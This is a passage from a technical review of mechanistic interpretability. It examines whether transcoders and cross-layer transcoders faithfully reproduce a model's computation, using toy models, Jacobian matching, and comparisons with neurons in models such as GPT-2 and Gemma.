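With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, $p \cdot x$ is 3 on the repeated input, so the feature has an activation of 1 and writes $p$, which is the correct output. On an input with only one nonzero entry, $p \cdot x$ is at most 1, so the feature stays off. The transcoder has memorized a data point for which the model has no special mechanism.

The features for the first three entries also changed. Their encoder vectors rotated so that the features no longer fired on $p$. This requires the features to respond to entries that the model's own neurons ignore, so the damage extends beyond the repeated input.

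The transcoder still gives the right output on $p$, but it doesn't compute it the way the model does. Lowering $x_3$ from 1 to 0.9 changes the model's first three outputs to (1, 1, 0.9). In the transcoder, the memorizing feature's activation drops to 0.9, so it writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An attribution graph for $p$ would show $y_1$ depending equally on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, although in the model it depends only on $x_1$.

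### How repetition and sparsity combine

Copying the model's neurons takes three active features on $p$, while memorizing takes one. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the training data and each active feature adds a penalty of $s$, memorizing reduces the average penalty per input by about $2rs$. Memorizing also causes errors on other inputs, so it is a net benefit only when $rs$ is large enough to outweigh them.

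Olah varied both and found that their product did control how much the transcoder memorized. The measure was

$$m(f,p) = \text{ReLU}\left(y_f(p)\cdot\hat p - \max_j\; y_f(p)\cdot e_j\right)$$

added up over all features. Here $y_f(p)$ is what feature $f$ writes on the repeated input, $\hat p$ is the unit vector in the direction of $p$, and $e_j$ is the direction of one of the first three entries. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores $\sqrt 3 - 1$, or about 0.73. A feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero, because it points more towards a single entry than towards $p$.

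Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so the conditions for this mistake are common. Removing duplicates from a transcoder's training data should reduce the risk. But the same passages often appear many times in the language model's own training data, so a memorizing feature in a real transcoder may correctly reflect what the model does.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is

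$$J(x) = \sum_{i\;\text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

where $e_i$ is the input weight vector of neuron $i$ and $d_i$ its output weight vector. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the computation. The Jacobian stays the same in both cases, so it describes the mechanism without these arbitrary choices.

Near $p$, the Jacobians for the first three entries of the model and of the memorizing feature are

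$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_T = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Jacobian matching adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the entries:

$$\left\|J_{MLP} - J_T\right\|_F^2$$

In this example, the penalty is 6, although the two outputs are identical on $p$.

Computing the whole matrix for a large model would take too much compute. In Gemma 3 4B, an MLP's Jacobian has more than 6.5 million entries for every token. Olah therefore uses an estimate that has the same average value:

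$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\left\|J_{MLP}\,v - J_T\,v\right\|^2$$

The vector $v$ is a random direction. $J v$ is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along $v$, and training software can compute this rate without building the matrix. If $v$ has length 1 and $K$ entries, the squared length of the difference averages $1/K$ of the full penalty, so multiplying by $K$ corrects for this. In the example, $K$ is 3 and the average squared length is 2, which gives 6 again. A single random direction gives a noisy estimate, but the errors average out over many training steps.

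With this penalty, the memorizing feature disappeared, but the features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated.

The method works here because the model and the transcoder give the same output on $p$ but different outputs near it. Matching the Jacobian makes their outputs match there too. Jacobian matching would not distinguish between two methods that give the same output on every input, because their derivatives are also equal.

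A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. Suppose a feature has an encoder weight of 100 and a bias so negative that its activation is only 0.01. If its decoder vector has length 1, it adds almost nothing to the output and only 0.01 to a penalty on the sum of activations, but it adds 100 to the Jacobian. Training could produce such features, which would correct the Jacobian but leave the wrong mechanism in place. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call the same trick gradient masking. A tanh penalty penalizes such features more heavily because it is closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

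### Why a perfect match would be wrong

The absolute-value model has no superposition, so its Jacobian contains only the mechanism. A language model's Jacobian probably also contains side effects of features sharing neurons. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other features. When the feature is active, all ten neurons are on, and the MLP becomes sensitive to changes in ten independent directions. Olah expects one of these sensitivities to be large and belong to the feature, and the other nine to be small side effects of the sharing.

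A transcoder that reproduced the nine side effects would match the Jacobian better but explain the model worse. The right score for a real transcoder is therefore below 1, by an unknown amount. This makes 0.3 hard to judge, though the features that contribute almost nothing to the match are still a problem.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* and found that larger transcoders matched the MLP less well. This trend is easier to interpret than the score itself, because the MLP was the same each time, so superposition in it can't explain the decline. In the perturbation tests, larger dictionaries also responded less like the model.

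They propose replacing the MLP with a different kind of sparse network, which computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\, x$$

Each component $t$ is active on few inputs, like a transcoder feature. When active, it applies a whole matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input instead of writing in one fixed direction. It can therefore respond to hundreds of independent directions of change, whereas a transcoder feature responds to only one. The new networks matched the Jacobian substantially better at the same number of active components, and the match worsened less as the networks grew.

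Part of this improvement comes automatically from the greater number of directions, and some of it may consist of reproducing the side effects of superposition. The new components are also harder to use in a circuit because they have no fixed decoder vector. Researchers can't calculate edges between them in the usual way and instead use them to label edges between SAE features, which makes the graphs more unwieldy.

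### Known units in trained models

A language model's MLPs are far more complicated than an absolute value. For a more realistic test, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. In each MLP, only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons pass on their values at each token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, which is the kind of structure researchers use SAEs and transcoders to find.

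They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For each neuron's output vector $u_i$, they looked for the most similar learned vector $r_j$ and averaged the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i, r_j)$$

| | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

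With this many features in 256 dimensions, random directions would score about 0.24. The SAE therefore scores only about halfway between random directions and the transcoder, even though its error is below 4 per cent. Learning the true vectors would have let it reconstruct every output exactly. The transcoder still scored higher when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the rule for selecting them.

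This is the clearest evidence that predicting an MLP's output from its input finds better features than reconstructing the output from itself. But the transcoder's score is not very good either, given that it had the right number of features, the right sparsity and an error of 1 per cent. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is an average, so the transcoder may have recovered some neurons almost perfectly and missed others.

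Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on an ordinary MLP from Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. They trained new MLPs of the same design to imitate its output, and counted an original neuron as recovered if a new neuron matched both its input and output directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A new MLP of the same width recovered 73 per cent of the original neurons. One with a quarter of the neurons recovered 6 per cent, although it could have recovered up to 25 per cent. The narrowest, with an eighth of the neurons, recovered less than 1 per cent but still explained 85 per cent of the variance.

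Even a network with the same design as the original, trained to give the same outputs, doesn't reliably learn the same neurons. The neurons it missed tended to be weakly active, so they had little effect on the reconstruction error.

### A function with two steps

These experiments each concern a single MLP, so they can't show whether a transcoder skips steps between layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and co-authors, tests this on a hand-built model with two MLP layers and no attention. The model computes

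$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Layer 1 has a single neuron, which reads these four:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the first neuron gives $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The second gets $-1 - 1 - 1 = -3$, which ReLU sets to zero. The other pair works the same way, so $g = 1$ and $h = 0$. Layer 1 then gives $i = 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 1$, which means true. If only one XOR is true, the four neurons sum to 1, and subtracting 1 gives $i = 0$.

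| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to confuse matters.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but the CLT had about two active features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Its layer-0 features wrote the output of the second MLP directly, using their second set of decoder vectors.

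The CLT had turned the function into a lookup table. It used eight of its 32 layer-0 features. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the unwanted outputs. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, a single feature fires and writes the correct values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ together. An attribution graph would show the inputs leading to this feature and the feature leading to the answer, with no intermediate steps.

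The real model depends on the intermediate step. Setting $e$ to zero after layer 0 makes the model compute $i = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, which changes the answer to false. In the CLT, the layer-0 feature still writes $i = 1$. The CLT therefore misrepresents the model's causal structure, although it makes no errors on the 16 inputs.

The PLTs recovered the correct steps. The layer-1 transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it fired only when the answer was true. It could also have read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which the residual connection carries to layer 1, but computing the answer from those inputs takes several features, while computing it from the four intermediate values takes only one. Sparsity therefore happened to favour the correct solution here, although it led a transcoder for a single layer to the wrong one in the absolute-value model.

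### Why skipping a step can be cheaper

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \cdots + w^2} = w\sqrt N$$

If $N$ separate features each write a vector of length $w$ to one layer, the total is $wN$, compared with $w\sqrt{N}$ for a single feature that writes to all $N$ layers. The single feature's total is $1.4w$ instead of $2w$ for two layers, and $4w$ instead of $16w$ for 16 layers. Lange and colleagues argue that this encourages a CLT to do as much as possible with features in early layers, which can write to all the others.

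Other sparsity rules make the difference larger. A rule that only limits how many features can be active, as in a TopK transcoder, does not penalize extra decoder vectors. The tanh in the usual CLT penalty has nearly the same effect for strongly active features, since it caps each feature's contribution to the penalty.

The saving arises as it did in Olah's model, where one feature replaced three by writing to three entries at once. Anthropic designed CLTs to make this saving by merging features that several layers repeat, such as the chain of seven Copenhagen features. But merging lowers the penalty whether the later features are repetitions or new steps. Lange and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result. If it does, cutting the connection between the layers should break the behaviour.

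The incentive doesn't fully explain the Boolean result, because the shortcut that the CLT learned was less sparse than the real mechanism. It had an average of about 2 active features over the 16 inputs, while a copy of the model's five neurons would have had 1.25. A better lookup table, with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron, would have been sparser than both, with an average of 0.75. Training must also have played a part, for example if useful layer-0 features developed first and left nothing for layer-1 features to contribute.

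### Does it matter if the outputs are the same?

When Lange and colleagues posted their results online, one reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested testing the CLT on values other than +1 and −1.

Such a test could easily expose a lookup table. Suppose a feature fires when $a - b + c - d$ is more than 3 and writes a quarter of this sum to $i$. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the sum is 4 and the feature correctly writes 1. On $(1, -0.6, 1, -0.6)$, the sum is 3.2 and the feature writes 0.8, but the real model gives $e = g = 0.6$ and $i = 0.2$.

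Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also behave like the model on new data, but argued that faithfulness requires more. One program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would multiply any two numbers correctly, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

The reader was not persuaded that this kind of difference matters, but for circuits the disagreement has less practical importance than it seems. Researchers use circuits to predict the effects of changing something inside the model, and the Boolean CLT predicts these effects incorrectly. Setting $e$ to zero while leaving $a$ and $b$ unchanged gives layer 1 an unfamiliar input, one that no ordinary input to the model produces, so the CLT also fails by the reader's standard.

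Another reader asked whether it matters which circuit a CLT shows if one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to explain how the model solved the task, and the model used two steps. A one-layer solution can reconstruct everything perfectly and still not explain how the model did it.

The objection that the model is tiny is harder to answer, and Lange and colleagues accept it as a limitation. A lookup table is practical for 16 inputs but quickly becomes too large as the number of inputs grows. If the function combined ten XORs instead of two, the model would need 21 neurons, but a table of the inputs for which the answer is true would need 1,024 features. A CLT trained on a large model may therefore have to keep more of the intermediate steps. But it only needs to handle the combinations that are common in its training data, which may be a small share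 of those possible.

Lange and colleagues also report signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma, where the true mechanism is unknown. Shabalin and Piotrowski report indirect evidence from public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the share of each feature's squared decoder length that belongs to later layers. The more a feature resembled one of the model's neurons, the smaller this share tended to be, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the same pattern could appear if several layers really do compute some features together, because those features would also write to many layers without resembling any single neuron.

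### Changing how cross-layer transcoders train

Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLT training but had not yet tested them systematically. They think the most promising is a penalty based on the sum of the individual lengths of a feature's decoder vectors. The penalty for writing to $N$ layers would then be $wN$, the same as for using $N$ features.

Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, replied that he had experimented a little with this penalty and seen little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The penalty also made decoder lengths vary more, which made the tanh harder to calibrate. He suggested an additional penalty on decoder length might help.

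The tanh may explain why so little changed. Suppose a feature writes to four layers, and its contribution at each layer would give the tanh an input of 2.

| Way of writing to four layers | Cost |
|---|---|
| One feature, lengths joined (the usual penalty) | tanh(4) = 0.999 |
| One feature, lengths added (the proposed penalty) | tanh(8) = 1.000 |
| Four separate features | 4 × tanh(2) = 3.86 |

The proposed penalty makes almost no difference to the single feature because the tanh has already levelled off. Applying the tanh to each layer before summing would give both solutions a penalty of 3.86. Hansen's result therefore casts doubt on one version of the repair, but not on the idea behind it. The spread of active features is also only an indirect sign of skipped steps, since a repaired CLT could have the same spread but skip fewer steps.

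Even if the penalty treated layers equally, the other reduction would remain. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the lookup feature replaces both $e$ and $g$, which belong to the same layer, so it still lowers the penalty by combining their two directions into one decoder vector.

Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps from the first layers to the last. This would also save a lot of compute, because in a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of decoders from about 3,200 to about 400. The restriction would not have helped with the Boolean model, where the skipped step was in the next layer.

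Lange and colleagues also consider penalizing large differences between layers in the number of active features. This penalty could do harm if some layers compute less than others, since the CLT would have to learn spurious features for them. They also suggest rewarding features whose activity follows that of the model's neurons at the same layer. In a model with superposition, this reward could make features resemble neurons that each have several unrelated meanings.

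Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a related idea on per-layer transcoders by initializing the encoder vectors near the directions that neurons respond to. This raised the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11 to 92 per cent at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. It also made training faster. However, the features started close to neurons and training preserved that similarity, so it isn't evidence that training discovered the right units.

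Jacobian matching, applied to each layer separately, could in principle address skipped steps directly. On $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, a small increase in $e$ raises the second MLP's output by the same amount. In the CLT's version, it has no effect because no active layer-1 feature reads $e$. A penalty on this difference would favour a layer-1 feature that reads the intermediate values. The Boolean model would be good for testing this and the other repairs, since anyone could check whether the missing step had returned.

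## Comparing different features on the same behaviour

Without known steps to check a large model's circuit against, researchers can explain the same behaviour twice, using different features, and compare the circuits. If the circuits contradict each other, one or both are wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

Two circuits can look different without contradicting each other. One may have a single Copenhagen feature where the other has seven, or leave out a step that the other includes. They conflict only if they imply different results for some change to the model. For example, if one circuit runs from A through B to C and the other runs straight from A to C, removing B should lower C if the first circuit is right and leave C unchanged if the second is.

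Agreement between circuits built from different features is weaker evidence when the dictionaries were trained on the same text with the same penalty, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If one transcoder memorizes a passage that is repeated in its training text, a second transcoder trained on that text will probably memorize it too. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common, as with transcoder features and the model's own neurons.

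### Path lengths in two kinds of transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLT and PLT graphs by the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output. They add up the strength of all such paths with at most $\ell$ steps:

$$P_\ell = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{\ell} A^i\right)_{t,e}$$

Here $t$ is the logit and $A$ is the matrix of input shares used for the graph scores. Dividing by the graph replacement score $R$, which is the total strength of these paths, gives the share of influence that arrives within $\ell$ steps. The average length is then

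$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\,\left(P_\ell - P_{\ell-1}\right)$$

In the invented graph used earlier to explain those scores, the token has a direct edge to the logit with strength 0.2 and a three-step path with strength 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378. The average path length, weighted by strength, is (0.2 × 1 + 0.378 × 3) / 0.578, or about 2.3.

On a prompt that asks for an analogy between capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. The PLT figure probably understates the number of steps in that graph, because the average includes only paths that reach a token, and longer paths lose more of their strength to error nodes.

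Short paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to break a graph with fewer links. But short paths may leave out steps that the original model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features in the PLT graph activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other across layers. The CLT graph has no such chain. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model uses this chain, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. Suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model would help test this, because the later Copenhagen features should weaken only if the model uses the chain.

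### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma

The team that built the Boolean model in the last section also looked for skipped steps in real language models. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small under matching conditions, with 100 million tokens of web text and about 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had a similar number in every layer. Both kinds of transcoder learned from the same model's activations, so the imbalance probably comes from letting the CLT's features write to later layers.

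The team had predicted this imbalance because the CLT penalty favours early features. But a CLT that only merged repeated features, as intended, would also have this imbalance, so counting active features can't distinguish merging features from skipping steps.

The team also compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B, built from a public CLT and from public PLTs. For each layer $n$, they calculated the share of positive edge weight that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

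$$c(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\,\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell}\,\sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of edges that start at features in layer $\ell$ and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly in a straight line with depth. With the CLT, features in layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of it. The prompts were a mix of memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. It is unclear how many there were, because the description of the experiment gives 60 and the caption to the results gives 45.

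Merging repeated features could again explain part of the difference, but it is hard to see how it could explain "nearly all", because the other 24 layers of Gemma would then have to compute almost nothing new on the way to the answer. However, the measure leaves out error nodes, so it misses any late computation that the CLT failed to learn. This comparison is also less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because the CLT and the PLTs came from different training runs.

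### The MIT licence

The two kinds of transcoder can lead to opposite conclusions about the same sentence. The MIT licence, which accompanies much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". After "and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The team wanted to know whether the model uses its general knowledge of grammar here or only its memory of the text.

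In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce the answer. One promotes words related to selling, including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs, including "edit", "build" and "sell". Both groups promote "sell". The present-tense features receive input from the verbs earlier in the list. The selling features receive input from features that recognize "and/or" and the context of a software licence, and directly from words specific to this licence. The team thinks the model relies mostly on general grammar, with a small memorized correction that supplies the particular verb.

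The CLT graph also has a feature for selling words and one for the commas in this particular list. But these get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The team found no counterpart to the present-tense features. A researcher reading this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word from the words before it and doesn't use general grammar.

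The team then had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts, to test whether the present-tense features are real and general. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the controls. Steering the features with a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction on the MIT licence from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence with a similar list, the same steering made forms such as "publishing" and "licensing" more likely.

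These experiments are good evidence that the features control verb form in several contexts, but weaker evidence that the model depends on them when it recites the licence. Pushing the model away from present-tense verbs could change its answer even if a memorized route would have produced that answer without the features. Setting the features to zero would be a better test. If the PLT account is right, this should make "sell" less likely relative to "selling" and "sale".

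One reader thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. The team replied that this was their point, since the training loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. The error nodes could help distinguish a feature the CLT failed to learn from a step it skipped. The contribution of an unlearned feature should appear in late error nodes, whereas if the CLT skipped the step, its early features would supply that contribution and leave little error.

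The team accepts that the CLT may be right. Nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence, and it may use a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate steps shown by the PLTs don't exist in the model. But there is some reason to trust the CLT less on this kind of text. A team member later said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which should have been the simplest, and that they couldn't yet explain why.

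### Why earlier neuron circuits were so large

Comparing features with neurons is more informative than comparing two transcoders, because neurons are parts of the model itself. Comparisons with neurons used to favour features heavily. On subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of Pythia-70M's performance, but fewer than 100 features and error terms to recover most of it.

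However, their "neurons" were entries of output vectors. The output of an MLP is

$$m = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $d_i$ is the vector it writes. Almost every entry of $d_i$ is usually nonzero, so one active neuron changes nearly all the entries of $m$. A circuit made of those entries may need hundreds of nodes to express what a single neuron did.

The entries of $m$ also have no special role in the computation. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all the entries of $m$ would change but the model's predictions would not. We can't do the same with the activations $h_i$, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead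 of (1, 0). The activations are therefore the fair baseline, because their axes affect what the model computes.

### Scoring neurons with RelP

Using activations made the circuits of Arora and colleagues about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. To close the rest of the gap, the researchers replaced integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models and took ten backward passes in their experiments. Their alternative, RelP, takes one. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, by a gradient from a simplified version of the model:

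$$\text{RelP}_v = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m_{simple}}{\partial v}$$

Here $m_{simple}$ is the task metric, computed in the simplified model. That model gives the same output as the original on the prompt, but its gradient treats the normalization denominators, the attention patterns and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP freezes that factor. Because RelP also freezes the attention patterns, it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, and attribution graphs have the same limitation.

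One complication is that each neuron in Llama multiplies two linear functions of its input, $g$ and $u$. With the frozen factor $s$, its activation is

$$h = s\,g\,u$$

If $s = 0.5$, $g = 4$ and $u = 3$, the activation is 6. Multiplying each of $g$ and $u` by its gradient gives 4 × 1.5 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. The neuron's inputs would therefore receive a total attribution of 12, twice its activation, and the error would double again at every further MLP on a path. To correct this, RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, which gives 3 + 3 = 6.

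With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of agreement sentence. Arora and colleagues selected the neurons for each kind using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. They used RelP only to rank the neurons and ran the tests on the original model. The rules gave the SAEs an advantage, because a circuit could include each error term as a single node.

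The earlier result therefore overstated how much more compact feature circuits are. But the new figure of 200 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1,500, because the models are different and Marks and colleagues also included nodes outside the MLPs. Both groups tested Gemma-2-2B, which allows a closer comparison. On that model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and they came close to SAE circuits.

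Arora and colleagues also ranked edges, starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores. Keeping about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read, gave a faithfulness of more than 80 per cent. The result may also be weak evidence that individual edges are right, because the ablated model, as defined, fixes only neurons at their averages. A neuron leaves the circuit once it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, so the test may only show that strong edges lead to important neurons.

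They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Tracing gave 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals, as suppressing the "Texas" features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

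The similarity between the accounts from two models and two kinds of unit is encouraging, but it supports the main steps more than it supports either circuit as a whole. The researchers knew which groups they were looking for and left out more than 90 per cent of the traced neurons. Steering one of the six groups, "state", also did not change the model's top answer.

### What learned features still offer

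The main reason to use learned features is that neurons are harder to read. One neuron in the agreement circuit has the automatic description "words indicating qualities or categories", but Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that activate it most strongly and found that it responds to plural nouns in several languages. A reader who relied on the label would have missed this, even though it is what the task requires. Another neuron responds to plural subjects in English when its activation is negative, and to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to" when it is positive.

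Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each sign of a neuron as a separate unit. They tested how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range of activations. A circuit may therefore be easy to explain on prompts where its neurons are strongly active and much harder to explain on other prompts.

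Features also represent narrow concepts better than neurons do. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase. The text that most activated the chosen feature contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the text that most activated the chosen neuron almost never did. Gemma 3 4B also represents the colour red with three neurons in one layer that respond to unrelated things as well, whereas the transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model uses such features, so they may be easier to interpret without describing the model more accurately.

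Neurons work better as a replacement model than earlier results suggested. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons, but their baseline switched off all neurons below a threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski got similarly poor results with neurons on Gemma 3 4B until they passed the remaining neurons' output through a trained linear map. Neurons then kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though their reconstruction error was still much higher. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore matter little to the model's predictions. With 10 to 100 active units per token, however, one family of public transcoders had higher graph replacement scores than neurons, though another did not.

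### Retraining with a different random seed

In later layers, neurons and transcoder features are often nearly the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely match one neuron. In a public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, these made up 7 per cent of the features in the second half of the model, but 53 per cent of those active on a typical token. A feature circuit and a neuron circuit may therefore agree about the late layers partly because they contain the same units.

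The other features depend more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random initialization. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of some feature in the other transcoder.

| Features in each transcoder | Recurring | Recurring neuron features | Share of activations from recurring features |
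|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

In the largest pair, only about 2 per cent of the features recurred. A circuit that relies on the other features could look different after the feature dictionary is retrained, even though the model itself has not changed.

Some of this instability comes from how these transcoders were trained. They used a TopK rule, and many of their other features barely moved from their random starting directions. Transcoders with a JumpReLU threshold were more stable. When these had 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what the remaining recurring features represent. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is right, because a CLT that skips a step to lower its penalty may skip it again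 with a different seed.

### The greater-than circuit

Researchers can also compare features with neurons on a behaviour that has already been explained. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

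Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to find the same mechanism with a CLT of about 590,000 features. Its full replacement model had a token accuracy of 59 per cent. The researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and took the features that contributed most to the ten likeliest answers. For each feature $f$ in layer $\ell$, they measured its direct effect on every possible year $t$ by adding up what it writes to all layers:

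$$\text{effect}(f,t) = \left\langle \sum_{i \ge \ell} a_f\, W_{dec,f}^{\ell \to i},\; W^U_t \right\rangle$$

where $W^U_t$ is the unembedding vector for that year. They repeated this with about 100 different starting years.

The CLT found features that promote later years, without the laborious experiments of the original study. But several of the most influential ones hardly depend on the starting year. One promotes years above about 60 whatever the input, so it would support 62 after a start in 90. Others affect the answer only for a narrow range of starting years, one only for 11 and another only for 6 to 14. Some features promote even numbers after odd ones or promote multiples of five, and one favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task needs.

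This looks more like a collection of special cases than the neurons in the original study did. A CLT could learn such a collection fairly easily, because there are only about 100 possible starting years. But the selection method could also produce this result. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, where the starting year was 11, so features specific to 11 were likely to rank highly. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts, as the original study did, might remove some of the distracting features.

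The measured effects also leave out anything a feature does through later features. For some features, the measured effects did not match the texts on which the feature was most active. For example, the feature that promotes years above 60 seems to respond to the latest date in a sequence, judging by those texts. The replication therefore shows that a CLT can find features relevant to a known task, but not whether those features work together the way GPT-2's neurons do.

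### What existing benchmarks score

Comparisons from different papers can also conflict. In the small transformer with known MLP vectors, Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder clearly beat their SAE. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that published comparisons of transcoder and SAE accuracy at a given sparsity rank the two differently. A shared benchmark could help, but the two best-known benchmarks don't rank whole feature circuits.

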